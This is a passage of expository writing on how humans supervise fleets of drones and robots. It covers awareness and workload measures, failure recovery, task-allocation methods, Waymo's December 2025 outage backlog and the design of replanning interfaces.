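Airline pilots have had the same problem. In 2009, a Northwest Airlines crew flew 150 miles past their destination, which Hart attributes to lost vigilance and awareness.

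A supervisor who relies on automated reports can't easily see what the sensors have missed. At the rescue robotics competition, one robot couldn't detect a sheet of Plexiglas, so its supervisor unknowingly ordered it to drive straight into the sheet.

Giving people more to do is not a good solution. In Hart's experiment, target tracking ran mostly by itself, and it went slightly worse for people who intervened more. Each extra 10 percentage points of utilisation went with about 6 points less tracking, while each extra 10 points of focused attention went with about 1 point more. These are weak relationships in a small sample, but they suggest that when software does a task well, people should monitor it rather than intervene. Intervening more did go with better results in finding and destroying targets, which depended on human decisions.

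A good display can improve the supervisor's awareness while reducing workload. For example, Wong and Seet point out that showing a drone's fuel as remaining flight time is more useful than showing it as weight, since the supervisor no longer has to convert weight into time.

### Watching for hazards on the ground and in the air

In the vibrating-vest experiment described in the section on alerts, Wang and colleagues measured both workload and awareness in nine women and nine men aged 24 to 35, all postgraduates or research staff. Each completed 18 short trials, nine with a simulated car and nine with a simulated drone. The vehicle travelled by itself for about ten seconds, then a sound announced a hazard and up to three other vehicles converged on it at 15 metres a second. Hazards could come from eight places around the car, all at ground level, and from 14 places around the drone, spread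 over three heights.

After each trial, participants filled in NASA-TLX and SART. SART adds a person's ratings of their understanding and of the attention they had available ("supply"), then subtracts their rating of how much the situation demanded of them. The table shows the average ratings when participants had only the camera pictures. Three questions measured demand, four measured supply and three measured understanding, so the last column shows each difference multiplied by the number of questions for that measure.

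| Part of SART | Car | Drone | Effect on overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 3.90 | 5.76 | −5.6 |
| Supply | 4.50 | 5.09 | +2.4 |
| Understanding | 4.99 | 4.30 | −2.1 |
| Overall awareness | 21.28 | 15.98 | −5.3 |

Across all the displays, people reported significantly lower awareness and higher workload with the drone than with the car. Average workload ranged from 5.4 to 5.8 with the drone and from 4.6 to 4.8 with the car. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower awareness to higher demand and lower understanding, since people reported having more attention to give with the drone.

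The table suggests a more cautious reading, that most of the "lost awareness" was people's sense that the drone trials were harder. The increase in demand alone was larger than the whole fall in the awareness score. Understanding, the part closest to what most people mean by awareness, fell by only 0.7 points on a ten-point scale. Demand also correlated with workload in all six combinations of vehicle and display, at between 0.55 and 0.90, which isn't surprising because the two questionnaires largely measured the same thing.

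The vest significantly improved only one of the three parts of SART, understanding, and only when people also had the pictures. With 18 people, the study had little chance of detecting a modest increase in workload, so it doesn't prove that the vest adds no workload.

These results are weak evidence about large fleets. Participants watched one vehicle at a time, for seconds at a time, after a warning sound. They never had to switch between robots, remember one that was out of sight or stay alert through long quiet periods. The drone trials also had more hazard positions and a more complicated pattern of vibrations than the car trials, so the experiment can't show which of these differences made them harder. The most useful result for a fleet designer is that a scene with more directions to watch feels more demanding and is harder to understand, even with a single vehicle.

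### Feeling aware and being aware

Participants in the vest experiment also had to state how many hazards had approached, from where and in what order, but the analysis used their ratings instead. Ratings and factual questions can give different results. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison in which SAGAT, which freezes the simulation and asks questions, measured what people knew. Scores on SART, a rating method, were more closely related to people's confidence and to how well they thought they had done.

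In one study, licensed control-room operators filled in SART, a situation awareness questionnaire, and NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire. Their SART ratings of demand and supply of attention grouped with the NASA-TLX ratings of mental demand, time pressure and effort, but their ratings of understanding did not. A researcher who reports only the overall SART score may therefore present a change in workload as a change in awareness.

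Factual questions about a team of robots should cover some machines that have been quiet for a while. A supervisor is most likely to have lost track of these without realising it, so her ratings of her own awareness won't reveal the problem.

### Estimating workload and awareness live

Questions during a task interrupt the work and ratings afterward come too late, so researchers have tried to estimate a supervisor's state from physiological signals. *The eyes and hearts of UAV pilots* lists changes in pupil size, gaze, blinking, heart rate variability and skin conductance as the usual measures of workload. It also cites a study by Memar and Esfahani that linked gaze to awareness and target detection among people exploring with a robot swarm.

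Some systems are designed to identify the kind of workload as well as the amount. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) describes tests in which pilots from Wing, the drone delivery company, wore sensors while using a simulator. An algorithm gave separate scores from 0 to 100 for cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and several physical kinds of load. The researchers also asked the pilots to rate the same kinds of load and answer questions about the situation during each task. Separate scores would help in choosing a remedy. If a supervisor's visual load is high but her auditory load is low, a spoken alert makes more sense than another icon. In these tests, though, the algorithm processed the recordings afterwards, so the scores weren't available during the tasks.

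A workload estimator also has to recognise underload. In *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025), people supervised one simulated aircraft under low, normal and excessive load while sensors recorded their eyes, movement, heart and voice. Under excessive load, they had to take manual control of tracking twice a minute, deal with several radio messages a minute and manage the aircraft's resources entirely by hand. Training an estimator on all three conditions makes sense because a remedy for overload, such as handing more work to the software, could make a bored supervisor even less attentive.

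Awareness is harder to estimate than workload. Kieran Smith and Tristan Endsley (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, combined several bodily signals to predict people's scores on objective tests of awareness. They report Q², which measures how well a model predicts the variation in data it wasn't fitted to. A perfect model scores 1, and always guessing the average scores about 0.

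| What the model predicted | Q² |
|---|---|
| Perception | 0.14 |
| Comprehension | 0.00 |
| Projection | 0.26 |
| Total awareness | 0.36 |

A Q² of 0.36 means that the model's typical error is about 20% smaller than it would be if the software assumed that everyone had average awareness. The model also did better than versions trained on deliberately scrambled scores. Eye tracking and EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, were the most useful signals for projection and total awareness. But the model had essentially no practical ability to predict comprehension, which makes sense because an eye tracker can show that the supervisor looked at Drone 4's battery reading, but not whether she realised that the drone would have to return before it had searched the gully.

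Even a much better estimator would raise many false alarms, because the lapses it looks for are rare. Suppose a supervisor has lost track of a drone in 10 of every 100 minutes, and an estimator classifies 75% of minutes correctly, whether or not she has lost track. It would flag 7.5 of the 10 minutes when she has lost track and 22.5 of the other 90, so only a quarter of its warnings would be right.

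The system's response to an estimate should therefore depend on how much harm a wrong estimate would do. Highlighting a drone that the supervisor seems to have neglected does little harm, since she only has to glance at it. Delaying a minor alert until she looks less busy is also fairly safe. Moving two of her drones to a colleague is a bigger step, because the colleague has to learn about them from scratch. Letting the software make more decisions could be worse, since she would return from a busy spell to find that the drones had changed their plans without her.

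A simpler use of eye tracking is to record how long it has been since the supervisor last looked at each drone. This may be more reliable than trying to infer her mental state. If she hasn't looked at a drone for ten minutes, the system should remind her to check it, whatever her heart rate is.

### Individual differences and training

Some of Hart's results may help predict who will cope with this work. People who played video games more than once a week did worse at destroying hostile targets, and Hart suggests that they were used to more stimulation. Six of the eight top performers had military experience, compared with 43% of all participants. The top eight included four of the 11 women and four of the 19 men.

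These findings are too weak to use for hiring. Moving one or two people in or out of the top eight would change the comparisons considerably, and comparing 30 people on many traits will probably turn up some differences by chance. The winner was a 19-year-old student with no military experience who said she was not very comfortable with computer programs. A recruiter looking for a typical drone pilot would probably have turned her down. The gaming result comes from a very slow task, and gamers may do better when a lot is happening.

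An employer would probably learn more from a trial shift than from a questionnaire. The shift would need to last for hours, because even Hart's participants paid more attention in the first hour than in the third. It would also need busy periods, because these results don't show that people who cope well with boredom also cope well with overload.

The argument for training is based more on the causes of lost awareness than on trials of training itself. Wong and Seet list inexperience and a poor mental model of the system among these causes, and they note that adequate training, together with a good interface, can support awareness both in routine work and when automation fails. For example, a supervisor who knows that her drones often drift in a crosswind will check them when the wind rises, without waiting for an alert.

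Trainers might also teach the runner-up's habit of returning to the screen often, or use eye tracking to show trainees which robots they neglected. Mastracchio and colleagues call for research on how often supervisors should switch attention and how long each switch should last. The answer will surely differ between vehicles that take an hour to cross a map and drones that can hit a tree in seconds.

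## Handling failures, alone and all at once

When Drone 4 stops in front of the trees, the supervisor has to notice, find out why, fix the problem or take over, and then return the drone to automatic control. She needs different information at each step.

To notice a failure, the supervisor has to know what the drone should be doing. A hovering drone is doing its job if it's over a warm shape, but probably not if it's over an empty field.

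When a drone reports "no clear path", the supervisor needs more information to diagnose the failure. Branches could be blocking the way, dirt could be covering a sensor, or the drone's position estimate could be wrong. A detour solves only the first problem, and if the position estimate is wrong, it could send the drone into a tree.

Before a supervisor takes over a drone, she has to know which of its automatic protections will stay on. Its software may still avoid obstacles if she gives it a new waypoint, but she may have to avoid them herself if she steers by hand. She also needs to know how much battery the drone has left and which other drones are waiting for her attention.

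Returning a drone to automatic control is easy to get wrong. Suppose she flies Drone 4 around the trees and switches it back. If its planner still treats the gap between the trees as the shortest route, the drone may turn round and get stuck again. She has to check that the cause of the failure is gone, that the software has her new instructions and that the drone is in automatic mode. She would probably catch most mistakes by watching it for ten seconds.

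### Failures that no one reports

A failure that the robot reports is the easiest kind, because the software has already done the detection and sometimes part of the diagnosis.

Other failures produce no report because the robot's software finds nothing wrong. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot in one simulated tunnel that reached a junction and drove down a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter unexplored one. It was moving normally, so its status display showed no problem. Only a few of the 27 people watching noticed and corrected it.

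To catch this kind of failure, the supervisor has to compare the robot's progress with what the mission requires. Software can help by showing how much new ground each drone has covered in the past five minutes. It can also compare drones with each other. The detector in the earlier alert example produced about six alerts per drone an hour, most of them false. At that rate, a drone with a working camera would go an hour without an alert well under 1% of the time, so if Drone 2 does, the supervisor should check its camera.

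When a drone loses communication, the supervisor can't tell whether it has crashed or is flying normally behind a ridge. She needs to know where it was when contact ended, how long ago that was, and what it is programmed to do without a link. Suppose Drone 2 flies at 10 metres a second and should turn for home after 30 seconds without contact. It could be 300 metres further along its lane when it turns, and it should be back in radio range soon afterwards. If it isn't, she has good reason to suspect a crash.

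Robots can also shorten the time they are out of contact. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of underground search robots that drive back towards the base to exchange data and drop radio relays to extend the network. The robots share their maps, so if one stops communicating, another can continue its unfinished exploration.

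### Repair, leave or reassign

The supervisor doesn't have to repair a failed drone straight away, or at all. Suppose Drone 4 has 300 seconds of searching left before it must fly home, and two other drones are waiting for her. Each second she spends on Drone 4 delays each of the other two by a second. The table uses invented figures to add up the search time the team loses.

| Choice | Lost on Drone 4's lane | Lost by the two waiting drones | Total |
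|---|---|---|---|
| Repair that takes 40 s | 40 s | 80 s | 120 s |
| Repair that takes 3 min | 180 s | 360 s | 540 s |
| Leave it hovering | 300 s | 0 s | 300 s |
| Give its lane to a spare drone (15 s to arrange, 60 s to fly there) | 75 s | 30 s | 105 s |

If k drones are waiting and the failed drone has L seconds of useful work left, repairing it beats abandoning it only if the repair takes less than

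L / (1 + k).

Here the limit is 100 seconds. With no other drones waiting, it would be 300.

Reassignment is slightly better in this example because a spare drone is available. If every drone already has a full lane to search, giving one of them Drone 4's lane leaves a gap elsewhere. Reassignment may still be worthwhile if Drone 4's lane contains the gully where the hiker is most likely to be.

The supervisor rarely knows how long a repair will take until she has diagnosed the problem, which itself takes time. It is sensible to set a limit, such as one minute, and reassign the drone's work if it still isn't moving by then. She can also leave a drone alone for a while, because some robots free themselves without a repair.

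### Who steps in, and whether it helps

Jiang and colleagues tested how well people judge when to step in. Their 27 participants were staff and doctoral students at Monash University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Eleven were novices, 11 had some background in robotics or AI, and five were experienced, with one to five years on the simulator. Each person watched one simulated robot explore four tunnel maps and could intervene once per map by giving it a waypoint.

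The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same events until they intervened. The researchers then ran the simulation forward from each person's waypoint and measured how much ground the robot covered. They counted the robot as needing help once it had been stuck at a planned failure point for ten seconds.

Novices intervened significantly earlier than the two more experienced groups, who gave the robot longer to free itself. Novices usually stepped in at an obvious sign, such as the robot stopping near a wall. Experienced participants also pointed the robot away from where it had failed, while others often left it facing the wrong way, which led to slow recoveries and detours.

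On three of the four maps, intervention generally helped, and the experienced group's robots covered the most ground. Across all the maps, though, robots helped by novices did not cover significantly more ground than robots working alone, and some novices made the result worse. On the map with the unreported wrong turn, the robot did better without people. Most people had presumably intervened over something minor, long before the wrong turn.

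Novices were also the most confident, at 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for experienced people and about 4.2 for the middle group. Only 19 people gave ratings, but the pattern is a good reason not to let operators decide whether they need more training.

The evidence for patience is weaker than it looks. Five experienced people is a very small group, and the statistical analysis appears to treat the 108 runs as if they came from 108 different people. Allowing only one intervention per map also penalized early action, because a novice who stepped in too soon couldn't correct the mistake. But patience is probably worth more with a fleet, because the supervisor can help another drone while she gives Drone 4 another 20 seconds to free itself.

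Most participants, especially the novices, preferred the robot to ask for help. They would then not have to guess whether a robot is stuck, unless its software has failed to detect the problem.

Robinson and colleagues report on 16 search missions in the field, totaling ten hours, in which teams of robots looked for objects such as ropes, drills and mannequins, either with an operator or entirely alone. The teams with operators found more objects, covered more ground and went longer between safety-related events, although robots working alone scored about as well in routine conditions. Operators mostly let the robots run, and stepped in to direct them to promising areas or through places where they tended to go wrong.

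According to Jiang and colleagues' summary of the study, the operators were experts, but some of their interventions were unnecessary or harmful. Robinson and colleagues cite earlier work in which operators contributed to more than half of robot failures. These results favour stepping in when the supervisor knows something the robot doesn't, such as where a hurt hiker would shelter, but give little support to stepping in because a robot looks slow.

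### Sending each failure to the right person

*Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (Genua, Boguslavskii and Li, 2026) proposes ARFA, a method for deciding who should help when a robot fails. It assigns each failure to the person with the highest score, and was designed for a robot with one remote operator and one local operator beside it.

Each failure has three requirements between 0 and 1: physical ability, cognitive ability and urgency. For each person, the software keeps a lower bound l and an upper bound u on their ability to meet each requirement r. The capability score is 1 if r is no higher than l, 0 if r is above u, and

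(u − r) / (u − l)

in between. Λ is the average of the three scores. The bounds start at 0 and 1, and the software adjusts them after each repair, depending on whether the person finished within a time limit.

The method then calculates a reward for each person:

R = urgency × (1 + τ) / (1 + urgency), where τ = 1 − average repair time / ε.

Here ε is a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, so faster people have a higher τ. Finally, the method subtracts C, the person's share of all the repair time so far:

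expected reward = Λ × (R − C).

Suppose Drone 4 is tangled in a branch that only a ranger on the hillside can reach. The ranger meets all three requirements, so the ranger's Λ is 1. The supervisor meets all but the physical one, so her Λ is 0.67. The ranger's repairs average 30 seconds and the supervisor's average 60, and each has done half of the repair work. The table gives their scores.

| Urgency | Supervisor | Ranger | Who gets the job |
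|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.26 | Ranger |
| 0.2 | −0.18 | −0.22 | Supervisor |

The second result is absurd because the supervisor can't reach the drone. This result has two causes. First, averaging the three abilities lets her strengths make up for a task she can't do. Second, at low urgency, R is smaller than C, so the bracket is negative, and multiplying it by a higher capability makes the score worse. A practical version should first rule out anyone who can't do the job.

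Genua and colleagues first tested the method against random assignment in 20 simulated trials of 100 failures each. It raised the share of failures resolved within their time limits from 78% to 95%. The local operator was certain to succeed under both methods, because simulated local repairs took at most 50 seconds and no time limit was shorter than that. The gain came from giving the slower remote operator fewer failures and more suitable ones. The remote operator's success rate rose from 55% to 82%. With an even split of the work, that would have brought the team to only 91%, so the method must also have sent more of the failures to the local operator.

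They then tested 20 people in pairs. A nursing robot collected medicines from shelves while both people solved Sudoku puzzles, and it assigned its simulated failures to one or the other. One person worked from a screen, and the other wore an augmented-reality headset and stood near the robot.

| Measure | Random | ARFA |
|---|---|---|
| Total time the robot spent waiting for or getting help | 313 s | 258 s |
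| Time to finish the whole task | 633 s | 572 s |
| Failures resolved in time | 69% | 85% |
| Difference between the two people's repair times | 132 s | 34 s |
| Sudokus solved per minute | 1.38 | 1.37 |

Finishing the task 10% faster with no loss on the Sudokus is a useful gain, but random assignment is very easy to beat, since it can give a remote operator a problem that requires lifting an object by hand. A simple rule, such as sending urgent and physical problems to the local operator and the rest to the remote one, might do nearly as well. The method also relies on the robot correctly identifying the failure from five known types. With only one robot, there was no queue of machines waiting for help, so the method would need another test before anyone used it for a fleet.

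### When one cause stops every machine

In the queue model, each drone needs help independently of the others. If six independent drones each have a one-in-four chance of needing help in any given minute, all six will need it in the same minute about once in 4,096 minutes, or 68 hours of searching. But if satellite positioning drops out across the valley once every 20 hours, the dropouts alone will stop all six together more than three times as often.

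Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single problem makes several machines fail at once. Identical machines are especially prone to it because they share software, maps, weather and radio networks, so a situation that makes one fail will often make them all fail.

San Francisco had a large common-cause failure on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car may request confirmation from a remote assistant that it can go if its software is uncertain. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the assistant can send the car a signal about the safest action but doesn't drive it.

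Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a "concentrated spike" in these requests. Cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the spike created a backlog, and some cars blocked junctions while waiting for an answer. Waymo (2026) later told California's Public Utilities Commission that some signals were dark from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for hours. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

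Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) gives the same explanation, but takes it from Waymo's statement, so it doesn't independently confirm the cause. The city's evidence is more useful for judging the harm. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters going to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled,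 but that figure seems to be the number of stops rather than cars.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* instead attributes the delays to a mobile network failure that cut the cars off from their base. That could have happened in places, but cars without a connection couldn't have sent a surge of requests, so Waymo's explanation seems more likely for most of the delays.

The reason the surge overwhelmed the assistants is less clear. About 70 are on duty at any time for Waymo's whole fleet. If all 7,000 crossings had happened in a single hour, and each had produced a request that took 30 seconds to answer, that would have been enough work for 58 people. So either answers took much longer than 30 seconds, many assistants were busy with other cars, or the system handled the queue badly. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raises the last possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic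 Jams*. He has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and suspects they can make delays spiral.

Cars also blocked other cars. If the first car in a line is waiting for an answer, answering the second car's request won't get it moving. An assistant who treats each car separately may not realise this, so the software should put the front car's request first.

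A backup channel is of little use if the same event overloads it, and Waymo's hotline for first responders jammed too. City staff called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo blamed the surge for these delays as well.

### Safe stops, spare staff and fewer requests

A safe stop gives the supervisor time. If all six drones can hover safely for five minutes, six simultaneous requests are only an inconvenience. A car that stops in a junction is much less safe. Smith wants the industry's definition of a safe fallback state to set a minimum standard, because a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't is a hazard to everyone else. Pulling over is better, but it leaves passengers short of their destination and needs a free space, which is hard to find in gridlock.

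Stopping also becomes less safe the longer it lasts. Drones use up their batteries while they hover. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that holiday gridlock in July 2026 drained the batteries of waiting Waymo cars, which then blocked traffic. A fallback that is safe for one machine may also be unsafe when several use it at once. For example, if several drones lose their link and all fly home at the same height, they may collide over the landing site.

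Spare staff shorten the queue. If six drones ask for help at once and each needs 30 seconds, one supervisor takes three minutes to help them all, and the average drone waits 75 seconds before she starts on it. With a second supervisor, the average wait falls to 30 seconds. But if this happens once in 20 hours, the second supervisor has little to do the rest of the time, and boredom causes other problems.

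Several teams could share the spare person, which costs less but works only if they don't all need her at the same time, as ten searches under the same storm might. Ten searches in ten distant valleys could share her quite safely. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) analyses this problem for remote vehicle operators, with staff numbers that grow in proportion to the number of requests that arrive together. It concludes that remote operation would still need far fewer people than a safety driver in every car.

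Cyprus Mail reports that after the power cut, Missy Cummings, whose drone experiments appear in earlier sections, argued that the US government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. That seems reasonable where stopped vehicles can block ambulances, but more staff will help only if the system sends them the right requests first. Waymo told the city it has since created a triage system, but declined to say when it would have more capacity.

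The third defence is to limit how many machines can need help at once. In the hiker search, the supervisor could allow no more than two drones over woodland at a time, so branches could never stop more than two at once. If three lanes are wooded and each takes ten minutes, searching them would take 20 minutes instead of ten. A robotaxi company can similarly keep cars out of an area or suspend the service. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, argued that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as cars began having trouble (Fortune, 2025). Waymo explained that it had wanted to get passengers to their destinations, and that the power company's estimates of when the lights would return were too optimistic.

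One instruction can also settle many requests. Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", its product director Chinmay Jain said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This is probably the most effective of the fixes because it prevents the surge of requests instead of processing it faster. But no person checks a junction where a car has misjudged the traffic, and a mistaken instruction would reach every car at once. Waymo could reduce that risk by having assistants check a small sample of crossings and withdraw the instruction if they found problems.

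Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. On 20 December, it suspended service about 55 minutes after these requests surged. An alert at 5 p.m. could have saved most of that time, but only if someone on duty had the authority to stop the service and was willing to strand passengers over an outage that might have lasted only ten minutes.

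## Revising the mission plan during the mission

When the ranger reports that a walker saw the hiker on a ridge outside the search area, the drones' plan is out of date, even if they are all working perfectly. Plans also go out of date when a drone fails, the weather changes or one area takes longer to search than expected. Decisions by other people on the team can have the same effect. Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues, in *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, describe emergency operations in which a commander allocates drones to areas while pilots look after individual aircraft. If a pilot brings a drone home because of bad weather, the commander has to replan.

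Planning software redivides the unfinished tasks among the drones based on their latest positions. The supervisor compares the new plan with the current one, then accepts, changes or rejects it. Once she accepts a plan, the software sends each drone its new tasks.

The drones keep moving while the supervisor inspects a new plan. A drone flying at 10 metres a second covers 600 metres in a minute, so after a long inspection the software may need to update the plan before sending it. The supervisor should also check that every drone has received its new tasks. If a drone is out of radio contact behind a ridge, it will keep following the old plan, and another drone may end up searching the same ground.

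### Three drones, four tasks and one failure

The planner has to give each drone an ordered list of tasks. A simple version of the problem is to

minimise T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₘ, with aⱼ ≤ dⱼ for every task j.

Here m is the number of drones, Tᵢ is the flying time of drone i, aⱼ is the time a drone reaches task j, and dⱼ is the deadline for that task.

Suppose three drones have to check four places, and one drone must reach the gully within eight minutes, before fog fills it. The table gives invented flying times in minutes. For simplicity, the example leaves out the time a drone spends at each place.

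| From | To gully | To ridge | To hut | To bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Drone 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Drone 3 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Gully | – | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Ridge | 4 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Hut | 6 | 3 | – | 5 |
| Bridge | 8 | 6 | 5 | – |

The best plan sends Drone 1 to the gully, Drone 2 to the ridge and then the hut, and Drone 3 to the bridge, for a total of 10 minutes of flying. Drone 1 then fails on take-off. The next table compares three ways to cover its task.

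| Drone 2 | Drone 3 | Total flying time | Gully reached after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, hut, gully | Bridge | 14 min | 12 min |
| Hut, ridge, gully | Bridge | 13 min | 11 min |
| Ridge, gully | Bridge, hut | 14 min | 7 min |

The best plan that reaches the gully by the deadline moves the hut from Drone 2 to Drone 3, although nothing is wrong with either drone. The obvious fix, adding the gully to the end of Drone 2's list, would get the drone there four minutes too late. Reversing the hut and the ridge gives the shortest plan of all, but it also misses the deadline. A supervisor who replaces only the missing part of the plan could easily overlook the option of moving the hut.

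With two drones and four tasks there are 120 possible plans, which a computer can check instantly, but with six drones and ten tasks there are about 11 billion. Software for larger teams therefore often looks for a good plan quickly instead of searching for the best one.

Ramchurn and colleagues used an approximate method called max-sum, in which drones and tasks exchange numerical messages. For each of a drone's options, a task's message gives the highest value that the task and the other drones could achieve. The drone adds up the messages for each option and picks the option with the highest total. The values reflect travel time, the task's priority and how well the drone suits the task. If a drone fails, the software removes it, and the remaining drones and tasks keep exchanging messages until the choices stop changing. If a person assigns a drone to a task by hand, the software deletes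 that drone's other options and reallocates the rest of the team to fit the assignment.

### By hand, by goal or by approval

Supervisors and software can share this work in several ways. With manual assignment, the supervisor picks a drone and a task for it, and the software only flies the drone to the task's location. She keeps full control of the plan, but after Drone 1 fails she has to compare the alternatives in her head while the fog comes in.

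She can also set goals and let software decide which drone pursues each one. A play is a goal with a ready-made method. For example, the single command "sweep the gully with two drones" could set the drones' lanes, height and spacing. Ramchurn and colleagues cite Miller and Parasuraman's "Playbook", a collection of such tasks that automated agents carry out when a person calls for them. In their own system, a user could similarly draw an area on the map and have two drones sweep it.

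Giving the software goals suits a supervisor who knows what needs to be done but doesn't care which drone does it. This works less well if she can't predict how the software will pursue those goals. An assistant that handles the details may help with this. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which a "robot proxy" helped operators plan and supervised less capable robots for them. Operators with the proxy explored more efficiently and had a more accurate picture of what their robots could do.

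Under the remaining method, software proposes a complete plan, and the supervisor has to check work she didn't do before approving it. *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) describes a system in which she approves only the list of tasks. The vehicles divide the tasks among themselves and can swap them later without her approval. This spares her from reviewing every small change and lets the vehicles continue when they lose contact with her.

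| Method | Supervisor decides | Her work after Drone 1 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Manual assignment | Tasks, drones and order | Working out a new plan |
| Goals and plays | Tasks and priorities | Little, unless the goals have changed |
| Automatic plan with approval | Whether to accept or edit the plan | Checking the new plan |

Real systems mix these methods. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020) describes DroneResponse, an emergency-response system in which people create plans, watch their progress, guide drones and decide what each drone may do. A supervisor could let drones swap lanes freely but require approval before they leave the valley.

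### Fewer clicks, but not less work

Ramchurn and colleagues compared manual assignment with automatic plans that people could edit. Twenty pairs of people from university departments searched for 20 hidden targets with six simulated drones. One person in each pair planned the search and the other identified targets in the camera pictures. Each pair did two runs of up to ten minutes with each method. In one of the two runs with each method, three drones failed at unexpected moments.

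| Average result | Manual | Automatic plans |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments made by hand, no failures | 27.4 | 5.7 |
| Assignments made by hand, three failures | 24.5 | 4.9 |
| Planner's workload (NASA-TLX), no failures | 28.9 | 35.2 |
| Planner's workload (NASA-TLX), three failures | 31.0 | 29.9 |
| Tasks completed, three failures | 2.6 | 5.9 |

People accepted most of the software's assignments and clicked much less, but the pairs found about as many targets with either method. The researchers write in their abstract that automatic plans lowered workload. In their table, this is true only for runs in which drones failed, and the difference was about one point. When every drone kept working, automatic plans raised the planner's workload by about six points.

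The gain in completed tasks is also uncertain. It was statistically significant for tasks at a single point but not for area searches or for all tasks together. With automatic plans, the average was 5.9 and the standard deviation was 8.1, which suggests that a few pairs completed many tasks while most completed few. Completing a task mattered only if it helped to find a target.

Checking the software's allocations probably explains why participants clicked less but didn't have less work. One participant described watching each new allocation "from the corner of my eye, just to make sure". Others moved a drone, disagreed with how the software responded, and then rearranged the remaining drones too. When nothing has gone wrong, a person who made the plan has little reason to check it, but a person who receives new plans has to keep checking them. After a failure, both people have work to do,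 and the software does some of it.

The run with failures always came second within each planning method, and performance fell as the session went on. Fatigue may therefore account for some of the apparent harm from losing drones. The comparison between manual and automatic planning is fairer because half of the pairs started with each.

Automatic planning also changed how people worked together. Pairs spent less time discussing the search before launch, and the planner sometimes helped identify targets in the camera pictures. This was a sensible use of spare time, but the pictures and the plan were on different screens, so the planner could not see the plan while helping. Camera operators often found their own job boring and turned their attention to the plan, which made them worse at finding targets.

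### How often to suggest a new plan

Software can produce a new plan every few seconds, far faster than anyone can check one. If each check takes 15 seconds, a supervisor who is prompted to check a plan every 30 seconds spends half their time checking. Prompts every 45 seconds take up a third of their time, and prompts every two minutes take up an eighth.

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested these three intervals with people supervising a simulated team of different types of unmanned vehicles. At the end of each interval, if the software had a schedule it rated as better, a button turned green and a sound played. People could also ask for a new plan at any time. Frequent replanning raised their workload and made the team perform worse.

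People who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own had higher workloads, and their vehicles performed worse. This correlation doesn't prove that ignoring the prompts caused either problem. People who were already losing control of the mission may have replanned more. About 35% of participants reported that the planner frustrated them, so bad plans could also have led some of them to take over.

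Clare and colleagues then let people choose the interval between prompts. The 29 participants had all used the simulator before. Each did three 15-minute sessions, which started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Participants could use a dial to change the interval to anything from one second to six minutes, or to turn the prompts off.

Participants used the dial in 62% of the sessions but tended to stay near the interval between prompts they were given. The median of their average settings was 30 seconds when they started at 30, 45 when they started at 45, and 93 when they started at 120. A default therefore matters even when people can easily change it. In the session that started at 120 seconds, 21 of the 29 participants changed the setting at least once, usually to get prompts sooner. Clare and colleagues suggest that waiting two minutes may have bored them.

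People found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when they started with 30 seconds between prompts. They destroyed the most hostile targets when they started with 45. On average, they looked at new plans about equally often and were about equally busy across the starting intervals, so extra replanning doesn't explain the worse results at 30 seconds. The prompts may have hurt performance by interrupting people, even when they didn't act on them. Each session also used a different scenario, and although Clare and colleagues consider the scenarios similar in difficulty, any difference between them could have contributed.

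In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Maere, Clare and Cummings (2010) credited the dial with evening out people's workload, because workload had differed between fixed intervals in the earlier experiment. But everyone in the later experiment had the dial, so this conclusion relies on comparing two separate experiments. The dial didn't improve overall performance. They still recommended giving it to future operators, which seems reasonable as long as the designer also chooses a good default.

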